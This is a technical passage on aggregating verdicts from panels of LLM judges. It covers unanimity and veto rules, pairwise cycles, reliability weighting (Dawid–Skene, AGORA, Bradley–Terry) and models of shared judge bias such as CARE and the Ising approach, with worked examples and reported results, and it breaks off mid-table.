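Suppose a judge flags 10% of good outputs and 90% of bad ones. The evaluator runs it three times and flags an output only if all three runs flag it. If the runs' errors are independent, the false alarm rate falls to 0.1³, or 0.1%, but the detection rate also falls, to 0.9³, or about 73%. The table compares this rule with others for 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad. Precision is the share of flags that are correct.

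| Rule | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 10% | 90% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| Any of three runs fails it | 27.1% | 99.9% | 100 | 2,683 | 4% |
| Two of three runs fail it | 2.8% | 97.2% | 97 | 277 | 26% |
| All three runs fail it | 0.1% | 72.9% | 73 | 10 | 88% |

Unanimity removes nearly all of the false alarms but misses 27 bad outputs instead of 10. If the three runs always return the same verdict, every rule gives the same figures as a single run. Results from real runs of one judge usually fall in between, because the runs share many of their errors.

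### Unanimity at MagicSchool

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, adopted a unanimity rule because false alarms were taking up its analysts' time. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's 21 automated checks, each with a judge and a rubric for one kind of failure, such as excessive praise or a mathematical error. A second judge re-examined 140,000 failures that the checks had reported over six months and did not confirm 94% of them.

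The company made three changes:

- **Unanimity.** Sixteen checks now run the same judge three to five times and flag an output only if every run fails it. The process stops at the first pass, so most outputs need only about one call.
- **Choice of judge.** The team chose between Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 for each check.
- **Softer rubrics.** Many checks now fail an output only if the fault is unambiguous or dominates the response. The rubric for excessive praise used to fail a reply with three such phrases. It now requires at least five, and the praise must also crowd out the teaching.

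On 2,482 synthetic test cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88 while correct flags rose from 24 to 43, which raised precision from 0.6% to 49%. The team also wrote 570 cases with obvious, serious failures. The new checks caught all of them, whereas the old ones had caught 73% to 100%, depending on the check.

Requiring unanimity can only remove flags, so the extra correct ones must come from the new judges and rubrics, or from a difference between the two audits. People reviewed every flag by hand in the later audit, but fixed rules helped sort the flags in the earlier one.

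Rohlfs and colleagues didn't test every change separately, but they give some evidence of what unanimity contributed. When they kept the rubric fixed on three checks and went from one run to three, flags fell by about 40%. Independent runs would have removed nearly all of the false alarms, so these runs must have repeated many of the same mistakes. But the reading-level check, which used a single run, went from flagging 11.28% of cases to none. The team's records suggest that the rubrics were the main cause of the overall improvement.

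The new settings may do worse on fresh cases, because the team tuned them on the same 2,482 cases. The 570 serious failures were deliberately obvious, so catching them all is weak evidence that the settings would catch subtler ones, on which repeated runs are more likely to disagree. Rohlfs and colleagues consider the trade-off acceptable for a queue that guides product changes, but not for moderation that must protect users immediately.

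### A veto for lenient judges

Requiring unanimity to fail an output makes a lenient panel even more lenient. Most of Jain and colleagues' judges were lenient, approving over 96% of valid feedback but rejecting less than 25% of invalid feedback. A veto, which rejected feedback if at least four of the 14 votes were "invalid", worked better than a majority vote. The veto's largest error in estimating the share of valid feedback was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote after the repairs. Missing verdicts hardly affected the veto because they didn't count as "invalid" votes.

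The veto still caught only 30.9% of invalid feedback, up from 19.2% with a majority vote. The estimate of the overall share of valid feedback was much more accurate than the individual verdicts, because the valid feedback rejected by the veto roughly offset the invalid feedback it passed. About 92.5% of the feedback was valid, and the veto passed 95.5% of that and 69.1% of the rest. In total it would pass 0.955 × 92.5% + 0.691 × 7.5%, or 93.5%, which is close to the true share. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four votes worked best, so another panel may need a different number.

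### Majorities that go in a circle

Majority votes on pairs of outputs can contradict one another even when every judge is consistent. Suppose three judges rank outputs A, B and C:

| Judge | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Majority votes on pairs of outputs can form a cycle with no winner. For example, if judges 1 and 3 prefer A to B, judges 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and judges 2 and 3 prefer C to A, each output loses one comparison by two votes to one. Averaging scores can't produce a cycle, because numbers always have an order.

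Researchers have studied such cycles since Condorcet's work of 1785. According to *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), cycles are common when the options are nearly equal. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as voters and found cycles in 51 of 57 subjects of a knowledge test. It searched many combinations of measures for a cycle, so the figure doesn't estimate how often panels of judges produce one.

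A single judge can also contradict itself. In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o compared ten answers to each problem. Its verdicts contained a cycle on 64% of programming problems and 38% of mathematics problems. Ten answers form 120 groups of three, so a few odd verdicts can create a cycle. *TrustJudge* (2025) found that most contradictions of this kind involve ties, as when a judge calls A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C.

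Hu and colleagues' method, PGED (Preference Graph Ensemble and Denoising), removes cycles in four steps:

1. Draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, ignoring ties, and add up the judges' votes for each arrow.
2. Put the outputs in order. An output with no wins left goes to the bottom, and one with no losses left goes to the top. If there is neither, the output with the largest surplus of wins over losses takes the next place from the top. Remove each output once it has a place.
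3. Delete every arrow that points from a lower output to a higher one.
4. Rank each output by how many others it can reach along the remaining arrows.

The aim is to delete as few votes as possible. Finding the smallest set of votes to delete can take too long when there are many outputs, so step 2 uses a fast approximation.

Suppose seven judges prefer A to B by 5 to 2, B to C by 5 to 2, and C to A by 4 to 3. A has 8 wins and 6 losses, B has 7 of each, and C has 6 wins and 8 losses. PGED places A first, then B, then C. This order goes against the majority for C over A, the narrowest of the three majorities. In the example with three judges, however, every output has three wins and three losses, so any order PGED returns is arbitrary.

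Hu and colleagues tested PGED by having three small models choose the best of ten answers to each question on five benchmarks. The chosen answers scored 53.7 on average with majority voting, 54.9 with the summed votes alone, and 57.0 when cycles were also removed. Removing cycles also helped a single larger judge, Qwen2-72B, raising its average from 53.1 to 55.0. Elo and Bradley–Terry, two standard ways of ranking from pairwise results, reached 53.6 and 53.9 with that judge. All these judges are old and weak by current standards, and stronger judges should produce fewer cycles. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports that earlier studies consistently found more contradictions with weaker judges.

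The mathematical guarantee for PGED assumes that judges make independent errors and that each gets a comparison wrong less than half the time. If most judges prefer longer answers, their votes may contain no cycle and still rank the answers in the wrong order.

Removing every cycle may not be worth the effort when the aim is to rank systems. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons behind most measured inconsistency often matter least for recovering the ranking. If three systems are nearly equal, their order hardly matters, and the evaluator can report them as tied.

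## Weighting judges by reliability estimated without labels

Fixed rules give the worst judge on a panel as much weight as the best. An evaluator who knows how accurate each judge is can do better with a weighted vote. Several methods estimate that accuracy from the verdicts, without human labels.

### How much a verdict should count

If a judge is right about a pass-or-fail question with probability p, its vote should have the weight

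ln(p / (1 − p))

This quantity is called the log-odds. The evaluator adds up the weights on each side, and the side with the larger total wins. A judge that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. If the first judge passes an output and two of the weaker judges fail it, the output passes by about 2.2 to 0.8.

The formula comes from comparing how likely the verdicts are if the output is good and if it is bad. For a good output, the chance of these three verdicts is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. For a bad one, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The verdicts are four times as likely if the output is good, so if half of all outputs are good, this one is good with probability 80%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum of weights. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) trace the rule to a 1982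 paper by Nitzan and Paroush and note that it is optimal for voters whose errors are independent once the true answer is fixed.

With these three judges, a majority vote is right 79.2% of the time and the weighted vote 90%. But the weighted vote just follows the best judge, because six of the weaker ones would be needed to outvote it. A judge that is right half the time has a weight of zero, and a judge that is usually wrong has a negative weight, so its "pass" counts as evidence for failing the output.

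A judge that leans towards one verdict needs two weights:

weight of a pass = ln(sensitivity / (1 − specificity))

weight of a fail = ln(specificity / (1 − sensitivity))

A judge that passes 96% of good outputs but fails only 25% of bad ones is much like the lenient judges of student feedback in the previous section. Its pass has a weight of 0.25 and its fail a weight of 1.83, which is why a veto by four judges out of 14 worked better in that section than a majority vote.

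### Why agreement reveals reliability

Suppose an evaluator has three judges' verdicts on thousands of outputs but no labels. Judge A agrees with B and with C on 58% of the outputs each, while B and C agree with each other on 52%. If the judges' errors are independent, the evaluator can calculate each judge's accuracy from these three agreement rates.

Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

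agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

which rearranges to

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1)

The left side is 0.16 for A and B, 0.16 for A and C, and 0.04 for B and C. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2p − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64 for judge A. So 2p − 1 is 0.8, and A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 60% for B and C.

The method needs at least three judges, because two judges give one equation with two unknowns. It also requires assuming that most judges do better than chance, because the square root of 0.64 could equally be −0.8. A would then be right 10% of the time and the others 40%, and the verdicts would look exactly the same. Rozza and colleagues prove that this ambiguity disappears when there are three or more possible answers, provided that errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong answers, and at least three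 judges do better or worse than chance.

Small samples are a problem when judges are weak. With 1,000 outputs, an agreement rate near 50% is uncertain by about three percentage points either way. If B and C happened to agree on 51% instead of 52%, the calculation would put A's accuracy above 100%.

### The Dawid–Skene model

The Dawid–Skene model, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, uses all the verdicts at once. It starts from a rough guess at the labels, usually the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps:

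1. Estimate the judges. Each judge's accuracy is the average probability that its verdicts were right, given the current labels.
2. Estimate the labels. For each output, use the judges' accuracies to calculate the probability that it is good.

The procedure repeats these steps until the numbers stop changing. Statisticians call it expectation–maximisation, or EM. Here are five judges' verdicts on seven outputs:

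| Output | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| 2 | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| 3 | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| 4 | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| 5 | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| 6 | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| 7 | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |

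Judged by the majority, A and B are right on six outputs out of seven, and C, D and E on five. Their weights are therefore ln 6 = 1.79 and ln 2.5 = 0.92. On output 7, the two passes now add up to 3.58 and the three fails to 2.75, which makes the output good with probability 70%. The first round has already overturned the majority, and further rounds strengthen the result:

| Round | Accuracy of A and B | Accuracy of C, D and E | Probability that output 7 is good |
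|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.7% | 71.4% | 70% |
| 2 | 94.7% | 61.2% | 99% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 57.3% | over 99.9% |

The estimated accuracy of A and B approaches 100%, at which point their weight would be infinite. Software usually caps the estimate to prevent this, and Rozza and colleagues cap it at 98%. Seven outputs are far too few for real use.

This example gives each judge a single accuracy. The full model gives each judge a table with the probability of every verdict for every true label, and also estimates how common each label is. The second step then uses

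P(label | verdicts) ∝ P(label) × P(first judge's verdict | label) × P(second judge's verdict | label) × …

For pass-or-fail grading, each judge's table is determined by two numbers, its sensitivity and specificity. For a K-point scale, the table has K(K − 1) free entries, or 20 per judge on a five-point scale.

### A test with nine small models

Rozza and colleagues tested the simpler version, with one accuracy per model, on nine models of up to 3 billion parameters. The models answered questions rather than grading outputs. The 1,560 questions covered science, common sense, law and other subjects, and all were multiple choice except 120 arithmetic problems. Each model answered every question eight times, and the method used the fraction of times it gave each answer. With several possible answers, the weight becomes ln(pm / (1 − p)), where p is the model's accuracy and m is the number of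 wrong options. A model that is right 60% of the time among four options has a weight of 1.50, and one at the chance level of 25% has a weight of zero.

The researchers fitted the weights on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, over ten random splits.

| Method | Needs labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, one answer per model | no | 63.0% |
| Estimated weights, one answer per model | no | 72.3% |
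| Equal weights, eight samples per model | no | 71.4% |
| Estimated weights, eight samples per model | no | 76.9% |
| Weights fitted on labels, eight samples per model | yes | 76.2% |
| Best single model | yes, to identify it | 75.0% |

Using labels to set the weights brought no measurable benefit. The label-free weights did about 0.6 points better, but this difference could be due to chance once the variation between fits is included (95% interval −0.6 to +2.0).

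The weighted panel's results are less impressive when compared with the best single model. With one answer per model, which matches how judges are normally used, the panel did worse than that model alone. With eight samples it did two points better, but most of the gain came from the arithmetic problems, where the best model overall was weak. On the two largest sets of questions, the panel and the best model practically tied.

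These nine models also suited the method unusually well because their accuracy ranged from 24% to 75%, which leaves a lot of room to improve on a majority vote that counts them equally. Kohli's nine judges, by contrast, were all between 64% and 72% accurate on MNLI. When Kohli weighted their votes by accuracy, the weights were so similar that they could do little except break ties, and the panel's accuracy rose from 72.0% to 72.2%.

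The estimation can also fail completely. When Rozza and colleagues treated each model's eight samples as one piece of evidence, accuracy fell to an average of 15.8% in 58 of the 84 possible three-model panels. The procedure had converged on the mirror-image solution, which treats every model as usually wrong, so it chose the answers with the least support. With one answer from each of the nine models, it also reached such a solution on every split when it started from an assumed accuracy of 30%, but never when it started from 60%.

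An evaluator can detect this failure without labels by counting how often the weighted verdict matches the most popular answer. They matched on 17% of questions in the collapsed panels of three, compared with 67% in the other panels of three. The method's confidence scores can't be used to detect the failure, because they averaged 99.1% even for the full panel, which was right 76.9% of the time.

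### Scores on a scale

The Dawid–Skene model treats the points of a scale as unrelated categories, so it has to learn separately how often a judge turns a 4 into a 5 and how often it turns a 4 into a 1. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, uses the order of the scale to reduce the number of quantities to estimate. AGORA is built on the graded-response model from item response theory, the same model that Choi and colleagues used to compare versions of a prompt. Here each judge has its own parameters:

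P(score is k or higher) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α × θ − βₖ)))

As before, θ is the output's quality, but 0 is now the average. The parameter α, which Ahn calls the judge's discrimination, is how sharply the judge's scores rise with quality. The thresholds βₖ describe how the judge uses the scale.

Suppose two judges each have a 50% chance of giving at least a 4 to an output of quality θ = 0.5. The first, with α = 2 and β₄ = 1, gives at least a 4 to 27% of average outputs (θ = 0) and 73% of good ones (θ = 1). The second, with α = 0.2 and β₄ = 0.1, does so for 47.5% and 52.5%, so a 4 from this judge is almost no evidence that an output is good. A judge's weight in the combined score is roughly proportional to α², so the first judge gets about 100 times the weight of the second when both are equally close to their thresholds.

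The thresholds account for a judge's leniency. If the first judge's β₄ were −1, it would give at least a 4 to 73% of average outputs, and a 4 from it would count as weaker evidence of quality in AGORA. Under the mean, a lenient judge raises the score of whatever it grades.

On a five-point scale, AGORA uses five parameters per criterion to describe each judge (one discrimination and four thresholds), while the Dawid–Skene model uses 20. If five judges score 50 outputs on one criterion, AGORA estimates 25 judge parameters from the 250 scores, and Dawid–Skene estimates 100. In one simulated setting that suited both models, Ahn's calculations imply that Dawid–Skene needs about 12 times as many outputs to reach the same accuracy.

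Like Dawid–Skene, AGORA fits these numbers by alternating between estimating the outputs' quality and estimating the judges' parameters. It also estimates how the criteria are related. For example, an incoherent summary is often also less relevant, so its coherence scores give some information about its relevance.

Ahn had ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, score 1,600 news summaries (SummEval), 360 dialogue replies (Topical-Chat) and 19,725 English-to-German translations (WMT22), then drew 100 random panels of five models. The table shows the average rank correlation with human scores, first when the method learned from only 50 outputs and then when it learned from the full set.

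| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat | WMT22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.518 / 0.543 | 0.715 / 0.703 | 0.441 / 0.434 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.536 / 0.558 | 0.718 / 0.705 | 0.439 / 0.438 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 / 0.561 | 0.702 / 0.717 | 0.420 / 0.438 |
| Mean without the judge that agrees least with the others | 0.538 / 0.562 | 0.719 / 0.710 | 0.452 / 0.437 |
| AGORA | 0.545 / 0.568 | 0.728 / 0.729 | 0.450 / 0.439 |

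AGORA's advantage over the mean is consistent but small. The correlation rises from 0.543 to 0.568 on the full SummEval set and from 0.434 to 0.439 on WMT22. Dropping the judge that agrees least with the others, which takes a few lines of code, achieves about three quarters of the SummEval gain. With only 50 outputs, Dawid–Skene did worse than the plain mean on all three benchmarks, as expected given how many parameters it has to estimate.

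A single judge, Gemma 4 31B, did about as well on SummEval as the average weighted panel, reaching 0.566. It reached 0.704 on Topical-Chat and 0.432 on WMT22. But an evaluator without labels wouldn't have known to pick it, and half of the random panels didn't include it.

The gains are small because averaging already works well when judges' errors are independent. In Ahn's example, the scores of five judges have correlations of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 with the true quality. The best possible weighting counts the last judge almost five times as much as the first, but it raises the combined score's correlation with the true quality only from 0.86, with equal weights, to 0.89.

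Weighting matters more when some judges are useless. Ahn tested this on 50 SummEval outputs by adding eight judges that scored at random to panels of five or seven. The mean's correlation with human scores fell from 0.523 to 0.410 and Dawid–Skene's from 0.522 to 0.438, while AGORA's hardly changed (0.550 to 0.548). The evaluator can check beforehand whether a panel is likely to benefit from weighting by calculating each judge's average agreement with the others. AGORA gained more over the mean when these averages differed more.

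### Pairwise verdicts

For pairwise verdicts, the usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each output a score s such that

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_X − s_Y)))

The Bradley-Terry model gives each output a score and predicts verdicts from the difference between two scores. If X scores 1 point higher than Y, X wins 73% of comparisons. Fitting the model finds the scores that best explain all the verdicts together. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, add one parameter σ for each judge and divide the score difference by it. With the same 1-point difference, a judge with σ = 0.5 picks X 88% of the time, while a judge with σ = 4 picks X 56% of the time and has little effect on the ranking. σ is meaningful only when there are several judges, because with one judge, multiplying σ and every score by the same number leaves the predictions unchanged.

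Qian and colleagues tested this on SummEval and Topical-Chat with eight open-weight judges of 3 to 9 billion parameters, all old and weak by current standards. They recorded the probability that each judge assigned to each output being better, and averaged the two orders to offset position bias. The table shows the rank correlation with human scores, averaged over four criteria:

| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
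|---|---|---|
| Average of the judges' probabilities | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Bradley–Terry, all judges equal | 0.494 | 0.585 |
| Bradley–Terry with a σ for each judge | 0.505 | 0.598 |
| Gemma 2 9B alone, Bradley–Terry | 0.504 | 0.594 |

Most of the improvement over averaging came from the Bradley–Terry model itself, and weighting the judges by reliability added only about 0.01. The best single judge again matched the weighted panel. Gemma alone reached 0.637 on Topical-Chat, higher than every version of the panel, when the researchers used only the direction of each verdict and not its probability.

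Modeling reliability also makes confidence intervals more accurate. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, use an equivalent model that multiplies the score difference by a parameter for each judge instead of dividing it. They simulated judges of unequal reliability and fitted the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which treats them as equally reliable. With more comparisons, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores less often, because they shrank around the wrong values. The intervals from the model with judge parameters still contained the true scores close to 95% of the time.

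### When judges agree because they share a bias

All these methods give more weight to judges that agree with the rest of the panel, but agreement is a good sign only if judges have no reason to agree except that they are right. Xu and colleagues state that their parameter measures how sharply a judge separates outputs along the model's learned ranking, not objective correctness. Similarly, Qian and colleagues' reliability estimates correlated at 0.90 to 0.93 with how rarely a judge's preferences went in a circle, but at only 0.67 to 0.72 with how well the judge matched human scores. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would never have circular preferences, and it would get a high weight on a panel of similar judges.

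The seven outputs above show the problem too. The Dawid–Skene model gave A and B high reliability estimates because they agreed on every output. They would also agree on every output, and produce the same table, if they were two versions of the same model. Their shared verdict on output 7 would then be one opinion counted twice.

Such double counting can make a weighted vote much worse than a simple one. Suppose A and B are each right 70% of the time and always give the same verdict, while C, D and E are each right 80% of the time with independent errors. A majority vote of the five is right 84.8% of the time. On a large set of such verdicts, the Dawid–Skene procedure, starting from the majority vote, ends up rating A and B as almost perfect and the other three as 62% accurate. Its final verdict always matches A and B's, so it is right only 70% of the time.

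Correct error rates don't solve the problem of dependence between judges, because adding up the weights still assumes the judges are independent. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives a case in which a method that uses every judge's true error rates, but ignores the dependence, is nearly certain to choose the wrong label. *CARE* (2026) identifies verbosity and formality as influences that can affect every judge on a panel but that the standard methods don't model.

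In practice, weighting usually does less damage than in the example with A and B, but its benefit is smaller too. On Kohli's panel of nine judges, the Dawid–Skene model lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7% and raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%. It made almost no difference on SNLI and RewardBench. No set of positive weights could have corrected the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong. In Rozza and colleagues' study, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 10 to 12 percentage points more often than chance would predict. Weighting still helped, presumably because the differences in accuracy were large enough to outweigh the shared errors.

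Ahn found that AGORA still beat the mean in 96% of the panels that contained two models from the same family. This is somewhat reassuring about related judges, but a bias shared by all the judges would affect both AGORA and the mean. Ahn acknowledges that AGORA inherits such biases and advises against using it to replace human evaluation when the stakes are high.

An evaluator can guard against the worst failures of estimated weights by checking whether the two judges with the largest weights are related or agree unusually often. If so, it is worth removing one and refitting the model. In the example above, removing B lets the procedure recover the true accuracies of the other four judges, and the panel is then right 89.6% of the time. Removing a judge works less well when the overlap is spread over the whole panel, as it was among Kohli's judges. The alternative is a model that estimates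 the overlap along with the judges' accuracy.

A few human labels can then show whether the weights help. If the weighted verdict and the majority vote differ on 60 of 2,000 outputs, people need to label only those 60 to find out which rule is more accurate, because the two rules give the same verdict on the rest.

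## Modelling the errors that judges share

Two methods are meant to estimate judges' shared errors without human labels. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues look for hidden influences behind the judges' scores. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian and colleagues add a term to their model for each pair of judges.

### When a shared bias can cancel out

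Suppose two judges each add one point for every step in quality. A hundred extra words also add a full point to judge A's score, but only half a point to judge B's. Leaving random errors aside,

A = quality + length

B = quality + ½ × length

2 × B − A = quality

If the extra words added a full point to both scores, no weighting could remove their effect, because every combination of the two scores would reflect quality and length equally. Weighting can correct a shared bias only if some judges have more of it than others, relative to how strongly they respond to quality. The evaluator doesn't know in advance how strongly each judge responds to quality or to the source of the bias, and has to infer this from how the scores vary together.

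### How CARE separates quality from other influences

CARE has two versions. CARE-SVD, named after a matrix calculation called singular value decomposition, is meant for scores on a scale:

1. Calculate the covariance matrix of the judges' scores and invert it. The result, Θ, shows how each pair of judges is related once the scores of all the other judges are fixed.
2. Split Θ into S − L. The matrix S contains direct links between particular pairs of judges, and most of its entries are zero. The matrix L contains the patterns that a few hidden influences create across many judges.
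3. Find the eigenvectors of L. Each one describes a hidden influence and gives every judge a loading, which is how strongly the influence moves that judge's scores. The matching eigenvalue λ is the influence's overall strength.
4. Take the strongest influence to be quality.
5. Score each output by adding up the judges' scores, each multiplied by the judge's loading on quality.

For step 2, CARE chooses the S and L that minimise

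½ × ‖Θ − (S − L)‖² + γ × (‖S‖₁ + τ × ‖L‖\*)

The first part measures how badly the split fits the data. ‖S‖₁ adds up the sizes of the direct links, and ‖L‖\* adds up the strengths of the hidden influences. Larger values of γ and τ therefore favour simpler explanations.

The sum in step 5 removes the other influences completely only if their loadings are orthogonal to those of quality. That means that multiplying the two sets of loadings judge by judge and adding up the results gives zero. Real panels rarely meet this condition, so the researchers also propose weights that subtract the other influences:

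weights = λ₁u₁ − λ₂u₂ − λ₃u₃ − …

Here u₁ contains the loadings on quality, and u₂, u₃ and so on contain those on the other influences. In simulations, the subtraction helped when the influences overlapped and hurt slightly when they didn't.

Step 4 assumes that judges' scores vary together mainly because of quality. If that is doubtful, the evaluator can have people rate a few outputs and pick the influence that best matches their ratings, or pick the influence with the most even loadings, since a bias may affect only some of the judges. On six datasets with human scores, *CARE* treated each influence it had found as quality in turn, and the strongest one always gave the lowest error. But in a simulation where most of the scores depended only on a bias, CARE-SVD's accuracy fell towards chance as the bias grew.

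The researchers also tested whether CARE could identify a bias they had planted. The panel graded answers to questions and consisted of ten small language models, two people and two simple programs, one of which scored answers by their length. These are some of the loadings:

| Judge | Loading on "quality" | Loading on "length" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.804 | 0.016 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.715 | −0.051 |
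| Gemma 3 1B | 0.243 | 0.595 |
| First person | 0.337 | 0.078 |
| Second person | 0.338 | 0.059 |
| Length program | 0.098 | 0.742 |

A plain average would give the length program the same weight as Mistral 7B, while CARE gives Mistral about eight times as much. However, five of the models had higher loadings on "quality" than either person. This could be because a single person's ratings contain random error, or because the "quality" factor partly reflects preferences the models share.

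### The version for categories and preferences

CARE-Tensor is meant for pass-or-fail verdicts and pairwise preferences. It assumes that each output is either good or bad and that one hidden bias is either present or absent, which makes four combinations. It uses the links in S to divide the panel into three groups with no direct links between them. For any three judges x, y and z from different groups,

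average of (x × y × z) = Σ π × μₓ × μᵧ × μ_z

The sum runs over the four combinations. π is the share of outputs in a combination, and each μ is a judge's average verdict on those outputs. CARE estimates π and μ from the averages over triples of judges, which form a table called a tensor. It uses triples because their averages usually fit only one solution, whereas averages over pairs would fit many. Grouping simulated judges at random made the error in the estimated averages more than ten times as large.

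CARE then calculates the probability of each combination for a given output. Suppose the bias concerns length and the probabilities are 0.30 for good and long, 0.25 for good and short, 0.40 for bad and long, and 0.05 for bad and short. The most likely combination is bad and long, but the two good combinations add up to 0.55, so the output is more likely to be good than bad. CARE again uses the strongest influence in L to decide which two combinations count as good, unless the evaluator has some labels.

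### CARE's results

*CARE* used panels of 11 to 20 models with at most 14 billion parameters each, all weak by current standards. The table shows the average distance from human scores on the six datasets that use rating scales, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Plain average | CARE-SVD | Reduction from the plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET (simplified sentences, 0–100) | 31.2 | 33.7 | 27.6 | 18% |
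| FeedbackQA (answers, 1–5) | 0.822 | 0.830 | 0.730 | 12% |
| Review-5K (research papers, 1–10) | 2.608 | 2.274 | 1.957 | 14% |
| Summarize from Feedback (summaries, 0–7) | 1.417 | 1.394 | 1.325 | 5% |
| UltraFeedback (assistant replies, 0–10) | 0.851 | 0.686 | 0.623 | 9% |
| Yelp (star ratings, 1–5) | 0.923 | 1.037 | 0.694 | 33% |

According to the paper's abstract, CARE reduces error by up to 26.8%. That reduction is relative to a majority vote on UltraFeedback, and a majority vote is a poor rule for a ten-point scale because it doesn't account for how far apart the scores are. Relative to the plain average on the same data, the reduction is 9%.

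CARE-SVD still had the lowest error on all six datasets, but not always because it had removed a bias. On FeedbackQA and the summaries it found only one influence worth counting, so the gain there must have come from weighting the judges unequally. The researchers also chose γ by testing values on a labelled 15% of each dataset. An evaluator without labels can't do that, and may get worse results.

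For categories and preferences, the two versions did best on different datasets. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Task | Plain average | Best of seven other methods | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 55.1 | 55.1 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| Toxic comments | 69.0 | 73.9 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| Better reply (PKU) | 72.6 | 73.4 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| Safer reply (PKU) | 71.7 | 73.5 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
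| Preferred reply (SHP) | 63.4 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Better summary | 68.3 | 71.8 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

CARE-SVD did worse than the plain average on three of the six tasks, by as much as 9 percentage points. CARE-Tensor beat the average on all six, so it is the safer choice for this kind of verdict. Neither table includes the best single judge, which often matched or beat the panel in other studies.

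Two further experiments tested CARE on known weaknesses of judges. In the first, adding emojis to answers moved the panel's score by 0.51 points on a ten-point scale with the plain average and by 0.38 with CARE-SVD. Adding a fake citation moved it by 0.33 and 0.23 points respectively. CARE-SVD removed only about a quarter of the effect. The second experiment used six kinds of worthless answer, such as one containing only the words "Thought process:". A majority vote accepted between 44% and 67% of them, depending on the kind. CARE-Tensor accepted none of two kinds and 37% to 50% of the other four. Every answer in this test was wrong, so a rule that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

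### A term for each pair of judges

The Ising model comes from physics, where it describes how neighbouring magnets line up. Balasubramanian and colleagues use it for pass-or-fail votes. Let J be 1 if a judge passes an output and 0 if it fails it. For good outputs, the probability of a set of votes is

P(votes | good) = exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ) / Z

The first sum has a term for each judge, and hⱼ reflects how readily judge j passes good outputs. The second has a term for each pair of judges. If Wⱼₖ is positive, judges j and k pass the same outputs more often than their separate tendencies would predict, and if it is negative, they do so less often. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Bad outputs have their own h, W and Z.

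Dividing the probability for good outputs by the probability for bad ones and taking logarithms gives the best rule:

log-odds that the output is good = b + Σ aⱼJⱼ + Σ bⱼₖJⱼJₖ

Each aⱼ is the difference between the judge's h for good and for bad outputs, and each bⱼₖ is the same difference for the pair's W. If two judges are linked equally strongly on good and bad outputs, their bⱼₖ is zero. If this holds for every pair, the best rule is an ordinary weighted vote, although its weights differ from those that assume independence. Otherwise, the best rule also depends on pairs of votes.

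Whether two judges agree can be informative even when neither verdict is informative by itself. Suppose half of all outputs are good, and judges A and B each pass half of the good outputs and half of the bad ones. Suppose also that they always agree on good outputs but agree on bad ones only half the time. Calling an output good when the judges agree, and bad otherwise, is right 75% of the time. A weighted vote that assumes independence gives both judges a weight of zero and is right only 50% of the time.

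This flexibility requires estimating more quantities. For six judges, the Dawid–Skene model needs 13 (two error rates per judge and the share of good outputs). The Ising model needs 28 if good and bad outputs share the same pair links, and 43 if they don't. Expectation–maximisation can estimate either model's quantities from unlabelled votes. Calculating Z exactly means summing a term for every possible set of votes, 64 for six judges but over four billion for 32, so large panels require approximations.

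### Three judges and a reversed verdict

Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example in which judges 1 and 3 share much of their training data and prompts and tend to vote together, while judge 2 tends to vote against them. Half of the outputs are good. The table lists all eight sets of votes. The last two columns are calculated from the probabilities in the paper.

| Votes of judges 1, 2, 3 | Share of bad outputs | Share of good outputs | True probability of good | Probability assuming independence |
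|---|---|---|---|---|
| fail, fail, fail | 0.18% | 31.96% | 99% | 99% |
| fail, fail, pass | 6.03% | 2.02% | 25% | 58% |
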